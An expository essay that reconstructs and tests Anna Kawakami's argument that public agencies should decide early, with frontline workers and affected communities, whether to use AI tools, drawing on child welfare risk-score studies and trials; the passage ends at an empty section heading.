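# Anna Kawakami on deciding whether public agencies should use AI

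## What Kawakami argues, and how it differs from repairing or refusing AI

Anna Kawakami is a researcher in human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers and how computers affect that work. She studies AI in public services and care work, such as child welfare, teaching and home health. After a computer science degree at Wellesley College, she started a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2021 under Ken Holstein and Haiyi Zhu. She expects to finish in May 2026, according to her CV. She also spent two summers as an intern in Microsoft Research's group on fairness and ethics in AI. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation that has published her work, lists the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy among the bodies that have consulted her.

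Kawakami argues that a public agency should decide whether to build or buy an AI tool before it works out how, and that the people who would use the tool or be affected by its results should help decide. She wrote nearly all her papers with co-authors, and the argument is as much theirs as hers.

### The terms

A public agency is a federal, state, county or city body that provides or allocates services such as child welfare, housing or benefits. Its frontline workers are employees who deal directly with the public, such as the screeners who take calls at a child abuse hotline. The affected community is the people whose lives the agency's decisions change, including, in the hotline's case, parents under investigation.

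Much of the dispute concerns predictive risk tools, which use past records to estimate how likely an outcome is for a person or family. Someone must first choose what problem the tool should solve and what it should predict, a choice researchers call problem formulation. This is hard because records seldom contain the thing the agency cares about. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps hotline staff in a Pennsylvania county. The agency is concerned about mistreatment, but the model predicts whether a child will be officially removed from home within two years. A recorded event that stands in for the real concern is called a proxy outcome. The degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure is called construct validity.

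Early-stage deliberation is structured discussion, before an agency builds or buys a tool, of whether to go ahead and under what conditions. Procurement is the process by which an agency buys goods, services or software from outside companies. The order used to be fairly clear, with discussion first and the contract second. In *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025) point out that generative AI makes buying and building harder to separate, since an agency can now buy a general service and develop its own applications on top. Such an agency may have signed the contract long before anyone proposes a particular use. For the argument to hold in these cases, "early" has to mean before each new use as well as before the purchase.

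### The argument in four premises

The argument below is a reconstruction, because Kawakami and her co-authors do not number their premises. It draws mainly on the case Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) made in *The Situate AI Guidebook* for a set of discussion questions they had designed with agencies and community advocates.

1. AI tools in public services often fail in practice, at high cost to people.
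2. Many of these failures begin in problem formulation.
3. Later repairs seldom undo such failures, and money already spent makes stopping harder.
4. Frontline workers and affected communities know things that the decision-makers lack, yet agencies usually leave them out.

So agencies should deliberate with these groups early, and "no" should be a possible answer.

The guidebook paper's starkest example for the first premise comes from Michigan, where the state's unemployment insurance agency ran a fraud detection system called MiDAS that wrongly flagged over 90% of its cases. The agency discovered this only after more than two years of use, by which time the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people. Cases like this show that failure can be very bad, but not how often it happens, because these papers include no count of the tools that agencies have deployed without trouble. The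 argument still holds, because when a mistake can reach hundreds of thousands of claimants, a few meetings beforehand are worth the time even if most tools turn out fine.

An AI developer at one of the agencies described an example of the second premise. Leadership had asked for a model to find fraud that nobody yet suspected. The developer told Kawakami and colleagues that it was hard to work out what the issue was, and that leadership seemed to regard the idea as "this cool thing we could do". The model would also have produced more referrals than the agency could investigate. Better training data might have reduced the number of referrals, but it could not have clarified their purpose.

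Researchers who start from a failed tool and work backwards will usually find a vague decision near the beginning. Successful tools may have had vague beginnings too, and the guidebook paper doesn't compare the two. The evidence supports the claim that a bad formulation can doom a project, but not the stronger claim that early discussion will identify the doomed ones.

The third premise has two parts. A technical fix made late in a project normally leaves the original formulation, and its fault, in place. And by then, Kawakami and colleagues argue, the team has put effort into one idea and is less willing to explore others. The second part needs qualifying, because agencies do abandon tools. Michigan stopped using MiDAS, and the 2025 policy memo criticizes the millions of dollars spent on technologies that agencies later abandoned. Past spending seems to make the decision to stop late and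 expensive, while staff keep working with a poor tool.

The earlier premises concern when to decide, and the fourth adds who should decide. Some of the frontline workers in the guidebook study had used AI tools that conflicted with the decision-making policies they already had to follow. Others expected a new tool to require extra data entry. A manager could easily miss these problems. The fraud case complicates the premise slightly, because a developer on the agency's own staff foresaw the trouble. Useful knowledge is spread across an agency, so the claim that frontline workers and communities have distinctive knowledge needs its own evidence.

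The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a discussion would bring this knowledge out and that the agency would then act on it. An agency could accept all four premises and still doubt this assumption.

### A question with two possible answers

Kawakami's argument leaves room for AI in government. The guidebook paper repeatedly uses the phrase "whether and under what conditions", and part of its central question is what an agency should plan for if the answer is yes. Kawakami and colleagues describe the potential for harm as vast and the potential to support workers and improve services as "similarly vast". They want agencies to get better at distinguishing proposals that would do harm from those that would help.

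The policy memo is, if anything, more favourable to adoption. Kawakami and colleagues propose a federal centre to train state and local agencies in choosing which AI technologies to buy "and which are best avoided". They find minimal evidence so far that the new products improve public services. Yet they worry that, without federal help, AI will be concentrated in well-resourced agencies while poorer ones fall behind, which suggests they don't think the tools are generally harmful. The proposed centre would advise agencies but have no power to approve or block their decisions.

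### How the emphasis has moved

In a statement of her aims, Kawakami sorts her research into three themes: how workers, organisations and society interact with AI. The themes are in roughly chronological order.

The papers from 2022 belong to the first theme. They examine how child welfare workers used risk scores, what they wanted from decision support, and how a better interface might help. As the title of one, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, suggests, they start from an existing tool and look for ways to make the partnership work. By 2024, Kawakami was mainly studying the managers and developers who decide that a tool should exist. The guidebook appeared that year, along with a companion study of how power relations shape agencies' decisions about AI.

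In 2025, Kawakami and colleagues widened their focus again to include home health aides and schoolteachers alongside social workers, asking why AI so often fails people in occupations that society undervalues. They call this recurring pattern AI Failure Loops. Their goal is "pro-worker AI", a term they take from economists, for systems that complement workers' abilities. In *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, a guest post she wrote alone, Kawakami (2026) contrasted this concern with the usual headlines about vanishing jobs, writing that the more immediate issue in many workplaces is "not displacement but failure".

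The stages of this work overlap. *AI Failure Loops in Feminized Labor* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a first short version of the later work, appeared only five months after the guidebook. The question of whether to have a tool was also there from the start, since workers in the 2022 studies were already questioning whether a statistical risk score was the right kind of help. That question has remained, and it now extends to tools already in use, with the 2025 paper calling for workers to have a say in whether and when to decommission them.

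The larger change is in whose interests come first. The guidebook paper puts affected communities near the centre. In her statement of aims, Kawakami now names augmenting workers' capabilities and protecting their power as "first-order priorities". The interests of workers and communities often align, but they can conflict. For example, software that makes a call screener's job easier may still send investigators to more parents' homes.

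Her talks cover similar material. The abstract for *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, 2026), a talk that Villanova University dates to 31 January 2026, follows the paper's almost word for word. In October and November 2025 she spoke at Harvard, Wellesley and TU Delft, all under the title "Designing Positive Futures for AI in Socially Complex Work With and For Workers". That title is close to her thesis title and gives her subject but not her position on it.

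### Repair

Two other responses to bad public-sector AI are common in human-computer interaction and in the research community around FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. One is to improve the tool. Researchers have developed methods for reducing differences in error rates between groups, as well as standard forms of documentation. The best-known form is probably the model card, a structured summary of what a model is for, how well it performs and where it may go wrong.

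Kawakami and colleagues object that most such toolkits begin after someone has decided to develop the tool, so the improvements that follow leave the underlying technology in place. One analyst in their study, whose agency had worked hard to make its algorithm fair, wondered whether "correcting for bias" made sense inside a system that was itself biased.

Kawakami's approach differs from repair, but the two overlap. Some impact assessments, in which an agency documents the likely effects of a system and who answers for them, also happen early in design, and a frank one could end a project. Kawakami and her co-authors reply that these assessments were not designed for joint discussion of the problem itself, so the difference is more in format and participants than in timing. The case for repair is that many agencies already use these tools, and early deliberation can no longer help a family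 facing a decision next week. Kawakami has done repair work herself, including a 2023 paper on training workers to weigh AI predictions against their own knowledge. She does not reject repair, but puts it second to deciding whether to use AI at all.

### Refusal

The other response is to refuse, and the three most relevant papers support refusal to different degrees. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Eric Baumer and Six Silberman criticized their field's habit of ending every study with ideas for a new system. They suggested asking whether a low-tech or non-technical approach could work as well, whether the technology would cause more trouble than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves a version of the problem that suits a computer instead of the problem itself. In 2020, Barocas and colleagues brought the idea to the fairness community in a conference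 session, *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, where they treated not building as a choice that deserves attention in its own right.

Neither of these condemns a class of tool, but Wang, Kapoor and colleagues come much closer in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They criticize software that uses machine learning to predict individuals' futures and bases decisions about them on those predictions. They examined eight consequential examples and found that the same criticisms applied to all of them and were hard to resolve by redesigning the tools. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a tool is not harmful. They do not call for a ban, and the paper ends with questions that people can use to deliberate about or contest a specific system.

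Wang's position is closer to Kawakami's than the labels suggest. Kawakami and colleagues cite Wang's paper to support their claim that failures begin early, and both Wang and Barocas joined Kawakami in organising a FAccT tutorial in 2025. They disagree about the starting point, since Wang and her co-authors presume against one technique, while the guidebook treats each proposal as an open question for the agency to answer. Someone could consistently hold both views, presuming against predictions about individuals and deliberating case by case about everything else, such as software that helps a social worker find the relevant page in a long file.

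### A tool that works and that nobody asked for

A hypothetical case shows how the three positions differ. Suppose a city housing agency wants to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent so that it can start eviction proceedings sooner. The predictions are accurate, and error rates are equal across racial groups. Missed rent is exactly what the agency wants to know about, so the model doesn't rely on a proxy. But the tenants reject the goal of faster evictions. If the agency is going to have early warnings at all, they want it to use them to offer help with arrears.

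There is almost nothing in the tool to repair. A model card would show that it works properly, and the tenants would be satisfied only if it had a different purpose, which would make it a different project.

Wang and her co-authors' argument applies to the eviction tool, since it uses predictions to make decisions about individuals. But the case rules out, by assumption, their criticisms about accuracy, mismatched targets and unequal performance. Two criticisms remain: a prediction doesn't settle what the agency ought to do, and tenants may struggle to contest a score. Both count against the eviction tool, but they also count, more weakly, against using the same model for rent relief, which the tenants might welcome. The tenants object to the tool's purpose, which a presumption against the technique doesn't address. Baumer and Silberman's second question, about whether a technology causes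 more trouble than the original situation, comes closer to that objection.

Early-stage deliberation addresses the complaint directly. One question in the guidebook is whether the agency and community members disagree about the goals a tool should address. Another is what problems the tool might create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. For the housing agency, a perfect tool would speed up evictions and, quite possibly, lead more families to seek shelter from another part of the same city government.

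Revealing the conflict doesn't resolve it, however. The current guidebook supports discussion among agency staff but doesn't require them to agree before the project moves on. The agency could record the tenants' objection accurately and still proceed. A defender of refusal would say the main problem is that the body that wants the tool still makes the final decision. Kawakami and her co-authors could reply that families on the waiting list for those flats also have a stake, and that a veto for any single group would need its own justification. The four premises allow for a decision against using AI, but they don't establish whose objection is enough to stop a project.

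## What child welfare tools show about failures that begin before a tool is built

Kawakami's first three premises are claims about what happens to real tools, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is a good test of them. Allegheny County has let outside researchers watch its staff at work, which few agencies do. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the tool launched in August 2016 after a four-year process that included competitive procurement and an external ethical review, so haste would not explain anything that went wrong at the start.

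### From a phone call to a score

A teacher, relative or neighbour calls the county's hotline about a child. If the report alleges abuse, Pennsylvania law requires an investigation, so the tool makes no difference. For most other reports, staff decide whether to investigate.

The call screener questions the caller and then searches county records on the people named in the report. The records include past contact with child welfare, criminal history and use of public mental health services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) explain in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers struggle to use hundreds of items systematically, so the county introduced a model that condenses them into one number. The county intended the model mainly for cases where the call is inconclusive.

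The screener runs the model, which gives a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest). If the report involves several children, staff see the highest score. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. Both can disagree with the score, but at 18 or above the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must record a reason for not doing so. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that 29% of children in these discretionary cases had scores of 18 or above between August 2016 and May 2018. Supervisors overrode the default for 21% of those children.

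The original version contained two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The other predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if it did. Staff saw whichever score was higher. In 2018 the developers dropped the re-report model after noticing problems with its target, and since then the score has reflected only the chance of foster care placement.

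### Removal is not the same thing as harm

The more urgent question for the people answering the phone is whether the child is in danger now. They ask callers whether there is food in the fridge and whether the parents have drug or alcohol problems. Cheng and colleagues point out that a child with no food at home would starve in less than two years.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) treat this kind of mismatch as a failure of construct validity. For example, courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their data use re-arrest as a proxy. Arrest rates differ by race even for crimes that racial groups commit at about the same rate, so a model can predict re-arrest accurately and still predict crime poorly.

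To expose the gap, Coston and colleagues suggest imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. Child welfare staff might ask it whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. They would then compare that question with the outcomes in their records. In rough notation, the hotline needs something like

P(harm if nobody investigates | this call and this family's history)

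whereas the Allegheny model estimates

P(removal from home within two years | this family's history)

with only a broad category, such as "neglect", to represent the call.

These probabilities can differ for several reasons. Removal depends partly on the agency's own decisions, so the model partly predicts what the agency will do. One screener said the county's involvement would itself raise the risk, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". Another said that most placements follow conflict between parent and child, not abuse, although Cheng and colleagues left that claim for others to check.

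The data also have a gap, because the county must investigate a family to learn whether removal follows. The investigation itself can change the outcome. If past visits led to support that kept children safe, the records show a good result, and a model that doesn't account for the visits may learn that similar families don't need one.

The target also affects which facts about a family seem relevant. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research on child welfare algorithms and reports a consistent finding that tools predicting maltreatment risk focus on families' deficits and overlook their strengths.

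More data of the same kind wouldn't fix most of these problems, because someone chose the question before anyone trained the model. This is good evidence for the second premise. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for fairness, since it is hard to say what equal error rates achieve when the errors concern the wrong outcome.

The developers, however, argue that removal is a reasonable proxy for harm, because they showed that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury later. Caseworkers don't decide who gets injured, so this is real evidence that the score helps predict danger. Coston and colleagues cite it as an example of predictive validity, one aspect of construct validity. They also accept that perfect alignment is generally impossible, so an agency has to decide how much misalignment it can tolerate, which depends on what people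 do with the score.

### What the staff did with it

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours at the county's office with nine call screeners and four supervisors. They observed 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the tool, and 14 decisions by supervisors. They also interviewed all 13 people.

The tool had been running for about five years, yet most of the staff knew very little about how it worked. The county had deliberately limited what it told them, for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. Screeners tried to learn how it worked by placing informal bets on what a score would be, or by running the model with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

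The workers mostly put the details of the call first. In one case, they believed the score was high because the inputs included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, they suspected feuding parents had pushed the score up by repeatedly reporting each other. Still, all four supervisors and some screeners consulted the tool when they were unsure, and one screener thought it might offset biases that came from cultural differences with a family.

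Staff also knew that an analytics team tracked how often they overrode high scores, and some admitted to following a score against their own judgement. One screener, who said the tool had never changed a recommendation, then changed one to "investigate" in front of the researchers because the score was high. The study covered thirteen people in one office, so it can't show how often this happens, but the incident shows that a tool that predicts a doubtful target can affect a family even when the worker thinks the score has no influence.

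Cheng and colleagues studied the same office's records. They compared the staff's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more, and measured the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap was 9 percentage points under the staff's decisions and would have been 20 if the office had followed the tool alone.

Days before the paper's conference presentation, county staff told the researchers that the data file contained errors in children's identification numbers and that the county's own analysts used different variables. The county sent a new file, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) re-ran everything in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper.

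| Share investigated, Black and white children | Original data | County's revised data |
|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% (gap 11.3) | 50.5% and 42.7% (gap 7.8) |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0% and 51.0% (gap 20) | 67.9% and 50.0% (gap 17.9) |
| Workers using the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% (gap 9) | 50.2% and 43.1% (gap 7.1) |

The main result held in the revised data, but the comparison between the tool alone and the workers changed. In the original data the tool was more accurate, at 51.0% to the workers' 46.5%. In the revised data it was slightly less accurate, at 48.4% to 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew any conclusion about which was better. They also doubted the comparison because it measured workers by how well they anticipated removals and repeat reports, which the workers weren't trying to predict.

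The county's leadership has said that it never lets the tool make decisions alone, so nobody has experienced the 17.9-point gap. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, but they tested full automation because critics fear that a future budget cut could lead to it. On the revised figures, the gap was about the same with the tool in use (7.1 points) as before it arrived (7.8). That comparison can't isolate the tool's effect, and some of the gap may reflect real differences in need. Still, it looks more as if the staff compensated for the tool's faults than as if the tool caused the kind of disaster that the first premise describes.

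For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), researchers showed 12 of the county's screeners and supervisors up to ten ideas for redesigning or extending the tool. Workers liked ideas that would help them understand a score, add what they knew about a family or give feedback. They were uncomfortable with some assumptions behind statistical prediction, including the idea that a family can be judged by the outcomes of similar past cases. A better interface could provide the improvements workers liked, but it would do little for someone who thinks other families' histories are the wrong evidence.

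### The critics, and a different failure in Michigan

Critics outside the county have also questioned the tool's design. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations come to abandon algorithms, cites both an Associated Press story about the Justice Department's scrutiny of the tool and *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 critique by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues that examines the values embedded in the tool. Such values are easy to find in the screening process. Showing staff the highest score among several children, for instance, is a policy choice, even though it looks like a software setting, because it gives more weight to missing a child in danger than to investigating a family needlessly.

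The county has answered its critics largely by pointing to the tool's accuracy. Its human services department has said that not using such an accurate tool might be unethical, and the ethical review argued much the same. An evaluation the county commissioned had more mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy improved for children whom staff chose to investigate and may have declined slightly for those they didn't, while racial disparities in investigation rates fell. The ethical argument holds only if removals and repeat reports are the right outcomes to predict, which critics dispute.

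Michigan's MiDAS fraud system shows almost the reverse pattern. Its false accusations did enormous harm, but its very high error rate doesn't show whether the state posed the wrong problem or posed a sensible one and built the system badly. Staff could probably have caught errors on that scale by checking a sample of flagged claims before launch. MiDAS is therefore strong evidence for the first premise but much weaker evidence for the second.

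### A trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county to test whether a tool like Allegheny's makes children safer, which interviews and hypothetical policies can't show. The lead developer of the Allegheny tool had built a similar one there, also trained to predict removal within two years.

Teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning in that county to discuss new reports. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. Households kept their original assignment if they were reported again. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through statewide hospital records.

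Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.03 fewer per child compared with an average of 0.17. On an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The teams chose better among the reports they had, without investigating more families overall or investigating high scorers more often.

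Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the tool available, teams appear to have paid more attention to family structure and changes in circumstances, which the score didn't capture well.

There are several reasons for caution about the size of the effect:

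- The result for the combined index only just passes the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the result for injuries falls just short (p = 0.068).
- The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the way they would combine them.
- A January 2025 draft by Grimon and Mills put the fall in injuries at 29%. The later version also corrects a software error that had made the narrowing of disparities between groups look highly significant.
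- The sample included only about 170 Black children, whereas nearly half the children in Allegheny's revised data were Black.
- The tool's lead developer supported the study, which belongs to a wider research programme that she helps to lead.

Even so, the Colorado trial is better evidence about children's safety than anything in the Allegheny studies, and it favours the tool. A second trial points the same way. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities. The fall in reports is harder to interpret than Colorado's hospital data, since placing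 more children in foster care could itself reduce reports about their homes. Together, though, the two trials are good evidence that these tools can help.

### Can late changes rescue a tool with the wrong target?

The Colorado result is some evidence against the third premise, that later repairs seldom undo a bad formulation. The target there had much the same weakness as Allegheny's, but the tool apparently did some good anyway. The rules for using the score may explain the difference. Colorado's teams heard the full allegation before they looked at the score, and then talked until they all agreed. Their training included examples of high scores that they should disregard. No score triggered a default, and Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing teams to investigate high scorers would have produced worse results. In Allegheny, staff received little training, a score of 18 triggered a default,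 and workers felt that someone was counting their overrides.

An agency can change rules like these long after it has bought the software. If they explain even part of Colorado's success, the premise is too strong. Changing what a tool predicts seems harder. Allegheny's developers stopped predicting repeat reports in 2018, but they kept predicting removal, which Grimon and Mills describe as one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's records.

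The trial is still consistent with Kawakami's argument. Colorado's favourable rules were there from the start, not added later to fix a failing tool, and setting such rules is part of deciding "under what conditions" to go ahead. The trial also compared the score with no new help. If the benefit came from saving workers a search through old files, a one-page summary of the family's history might work as well, without a prediction or a proxy. An agency is much more likely to consider that option before it commissions a model than after.

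Relying on staff to correct a score may also get riskier with time. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that decisions by less experienced workers matched the risk scores more closely than decisions by senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. Because child welfare agencies have high staff turnover, an office may have nobody left in ten years who has made these decisions without a score.

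These cases only weakly support the other half of the premise, that money already spent makes stopping harder. Oregon dropped its child welfare tool in 2022, and Grimon and Mills cite it as an example of states holding back over concerns about embedded bias. Illinois and Los Angeles County had earlier abandoned privately built tools after brief trials, although Cheng and colleagues note that Los Angeles then turned to the team behind Allegheny's tool. Allegheny has kept its screening tool and added a model for Hello Baby, a programme that offers families early support. *AI Mismatches* (2025), which compares the two, still gives the screening tool's target as foster care placement within two years, the outcome that call screeners were questioning in 2021.

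## Who should take part in the decision, and why they seldom do

In their fourth premise, Kawakami and her co-authors say that frontline workers and affected communities know things that decision-makers don't, and that agencies usually leave them out. The Allegheny screeners' objection to what their tool predicts is an example of this knowledge. A manager might accept that these groups know such things and still have reasons for leaving them out, so it helps to hear from the managers.

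### Inside three agencies

For *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed people who shape these decisions. The title refers to the anthropologist Laura Nader's 1972 call for her field to "study up", meaning to study people with power. The researchers approached 19 American agencies that had used or considered AI in human services, and three took part. They spoke to 16 people: six who ran agencies or departments, six who built or evaluated AI tools, and four from frontline services, half of them in leadership roles. Each interview included a design exercise in which participants suggested what an agency should consider before adopting a tool.

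Most of the leaders and developers wanted more AI, but some of their colleagues didn't. One manager's team had built a risk score for child welfare that the agency never used, because a director opposed it. The director had been a teenage parent from a minority group, and she wondered what the score would have done to her own family. The manager believed it would have rated her as very low risk. Her question came from experience of child services, and she had the authority to stop the project.

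When frontline workers objected, leaders tended to assume the workers had misunderstood. One developer thought popular media had given machine learning a "mystique", and said workers kept fearing for their jobs no matter how often the agency reassured them. A leader said it was hard to "convince non-data people".

The frontline staff in the study had more practical worries. A tool needs consistent data, and someone has to enter it. One worker who had piloted a tool was tired of hearing that it only took the push of a button. A researcher at another agency had noticed the same problem. Colleagues suggested filling in the data automatically, but the developers didn't control the system that held it. Another worker had tested a tool meant to help decide when children in care could go home, and expected attorneys to use a reassuring score to argue for returning children to a home where staff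 knew of drug use and violence.

A manager could easily overlook problems like these, but this is weak evidence that managers misread their staff. All four frontline participants seem to have come from one agency, and the leaders who talked about fear of job losses may have worked in another, so they could have been describing their own staff accurately. The same five researchers also wrote the guidebook paper, and the two studies appear to share interviews, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other.

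The study is more convincing about when agencies consult workers. Agencies typically asked frontline leaders whether a model's most influential variables made sense, then asked workers to try out a nearly finished tool. One worker said colleagues took part in the pilot without really evaluating the tool. They may have been too busy, unsure what the developers wanted to know, or afraid of insulting them. Frontline staff had no say in what the model predicted or whether they could overrule it.

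Leaders also felt pressure from above. Vendors could refuse to explain the tools they sold. Attorneys had advised some leaders not to build new tools, in case someone used the output against the agency in court. One leader avoided attorneys altogether because they "only consider the risks and not the benefits". City staff said federal guidance was written for agencies that could appoint people such as algorithm auditors, but they had no such posts.

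Leaders had the least contact with affected communities. Several wanted more, but they didn't know whom to invite, how to pay them or how to arrange meetings outside office hours. One agency got ethical advice from a committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. At another agency, a leader doubted that people without technical knowledge could follow the discussion. A researcher at one agency worried instead about the analysts, having watched well-meaning ones fail to understand what local people told them.

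The interviews included no parents or other service users, so they can't show what these people would have contributed. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that used comic strips and other prompts to discuss AI projects with community members. Participants questioned whether the developers were solving a relevant problem and raised wider issues the developers had missed. But the paper also finds limited evidence that participation leads to responsible AI, so it is unclear whether such criticism produces better tools.

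### How a poor tool can hide good work

Agencies keep leaving out the same kinds of worker, and practical obstacles don't explain why. In their paper on AI Failure Loops, Kawakami and colleagues suggest the reason is the workers' low status. They look at social work, home health care and schoolteaching, which Americans long regarded as women's work and which women still mostly do. About 85% of social workers are women, and jobs like these pay less than others that require similar education. When managers and developers undervalue what these workers know, they overestimate how much of the job software can do. The resulting tool suits the work badly, and its failure makes the workers' skill even harder to see.

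Kawakami and colleagues identify six failure modes and find all of them in social work. In Allegheny, the trouble started with *expertise misunderstanding*. The tool estimated risk over two years, while screeners' training and the law required them to assess immediate danger. Nobody corrected this because of *design exclusion*. The developers surveyed social workers only after building the model, and mainly to check that the workers had understood the training. The agency put *managerial over worker needs* by seeking more efficient decisions when workers would have preferred help making sense of the evidence.

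The county's comparison of workers with the model was an *inappropriate evaluation*, since it judged workers by how well they predicted the outcome the model was built to predict. *Forced use* followed, because screeners had to run the tool and felt there was a limit to how often they could disagree with it. The last mode is *unwarranted blame*. A worker who sent in feedback about a score said the usual response was to explain why the score was right. Anyone who believes that workers just don't understand algorithms will see their complaints as proof, and the same mistake can then be repeated in the next tool.

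However, Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena report in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that the county's records list caseworkers and supervisors among the people it consulted, and that the county held three meetings early in the project. Some staff may therefore have heard about the tool before it was finished, but attending a meeting would not necessarily have given them a say in what the model predicts.

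Judges can ignore a defendant's risk score without endangering their jobs, and doctors ignored so much expensive decision-support software that developers began to ask them what they needed. Kawakami and colleagues argue that the power to ignore a tool gives developers a reason to consult its users. Social workers often lack that power, and home health aides get even less attention. A 2022 survey found only nine studies of technology to support aides, and in seven of those, aides were one of several groups of intended users.

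Status may not be the whole explanation, since hospitals presumably also have more to spend on software than child welfare offices do. Teachers don't fit the theory neatly either. Some managed to abandon AI tutoring systems, but school districts and developers tended to blame teachers when such systems failed. High status also didn't protect doctors from bad tools, as most medical AI has brought them little benefit. Low status is probably a better explanation for why failures continue than for why they start.

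Indiana is a more direct example of what can happen when a state underrates its caseworkers. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, describes how the state replaced face-to-face interviews for Medicaid and food benefits with online forms and a call centre. The new staff were too inexperienced for the complicated calls, and denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. This wasn't an AI project, but it suggests the caseworkers had been doing skilled work that the planners hadn't noticed.

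Nobody knows how common these loops are. Kawakami and colleagues carried out a focused rather than systematic literature review, and chose the three occupations because they had already worked with people in them. They developed the theory from these cases, so the same cases can't test it. Their claim that bad tools lower workers' standing has the weakest support, because the review doesn't measure standing before and after a tool arrives. They also judge tools mainly by what they do for workers. The Colorado trial measured injuries to children and found some evidence that a similar tool helped, so a tool that serves workers badly could still do good.

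### Workers can't speak for families

Workers and families may want different things from the same tool. The worker who tested the reunification tool worried that attorneys would misuse a reassuring score. But that score might be the best evidence in favour of a parent whose caseworker had misjudged them. If the agency consulted only the worker, it would hear about misuse of the score but not about the danger of trusting the caseworker too much.

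Workers can also be biased. Allegheny's staff narrowed the racial gap that the tool's scores implied, but they were already investigating Black children more often than white children before the tool was introduced. That difference may not all be due to bias, but it is a good reason not to treat workers' judgement as the standard a tool has to meet.

Kawakami and colleagues note that home health aides and teachers tend to put their clients' needs before their own in design sessions, unless designers encourage them to do otherwise. This makes them sympathetic representatives of their clients, but they may still be wrong about what their clients want.

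The people affected also disagree with each other. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, whose attitudes ranged from enthusiasm to resistance. A committee with two or three parents can't represent that range. An agency would do better to hear from workers and families separately and record where they disagree.

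### When consultation changes nothing

An agency can also invite everyone to take part and still carry on as planned. Pandey and Saxena argue that the way agencies document participation makes this likely, a problem they call the legibility trap. Agencies show that they have consulted people by recording things like the number of meetings and the themes of the comments, and they choose these categories before anyone has spoken. The categories can accommodate a concern about data security, but not a demand that the system not be built.

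Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three projects, including the Allegheny tool. Allegheny County called community engagement a priority, but the "community" it listed was mostly professionals, such as service providers, advocacy groups and its own staff. None of the documents shows affected families taking part. At the meetings, presenters explained that the tool used only data the county already held. That didn't address families' objection, raised in separate research, to treating poverty as a sign of risk.

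Detroit did hold public hearings. Its police had acquired facial recognition in 2017 without the council's approval, and in 2020 campaigners urged the council not to extend the contract. One campaigner, Tawana Petty, said the police were using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and one councilmember explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena think the council treated an argument about racial injustice as just one preference among several. But the councilmembers may have understood the objection and disagreed with it, and the documents don't show which happened.

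Oakland is a partial exception. A city ordinance bars the council from approving surveillance technology until it has considered the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of failing to hand over documents the commission had requested.

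Three projects, two of them about policing, can show that consultation is sometimes empty, but not that it usually is. Kawakami and colleagues share the concern, though, and warn of "participation washing", in which managers use a little worker involvement to justify a tool they already wanted. They note that participatory design began in Scandinavia with the support of strong unions, and they advise researchers to pay workers for their time and to cooperate with unions instead of relying on managers for access.

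The director who blocked the risk score had relevant experience and the power to act on it. The fourth premise is a reason for an agency to listen to people with such experience, but it doesn't give them any power.

### Does more capable AI change the argument?

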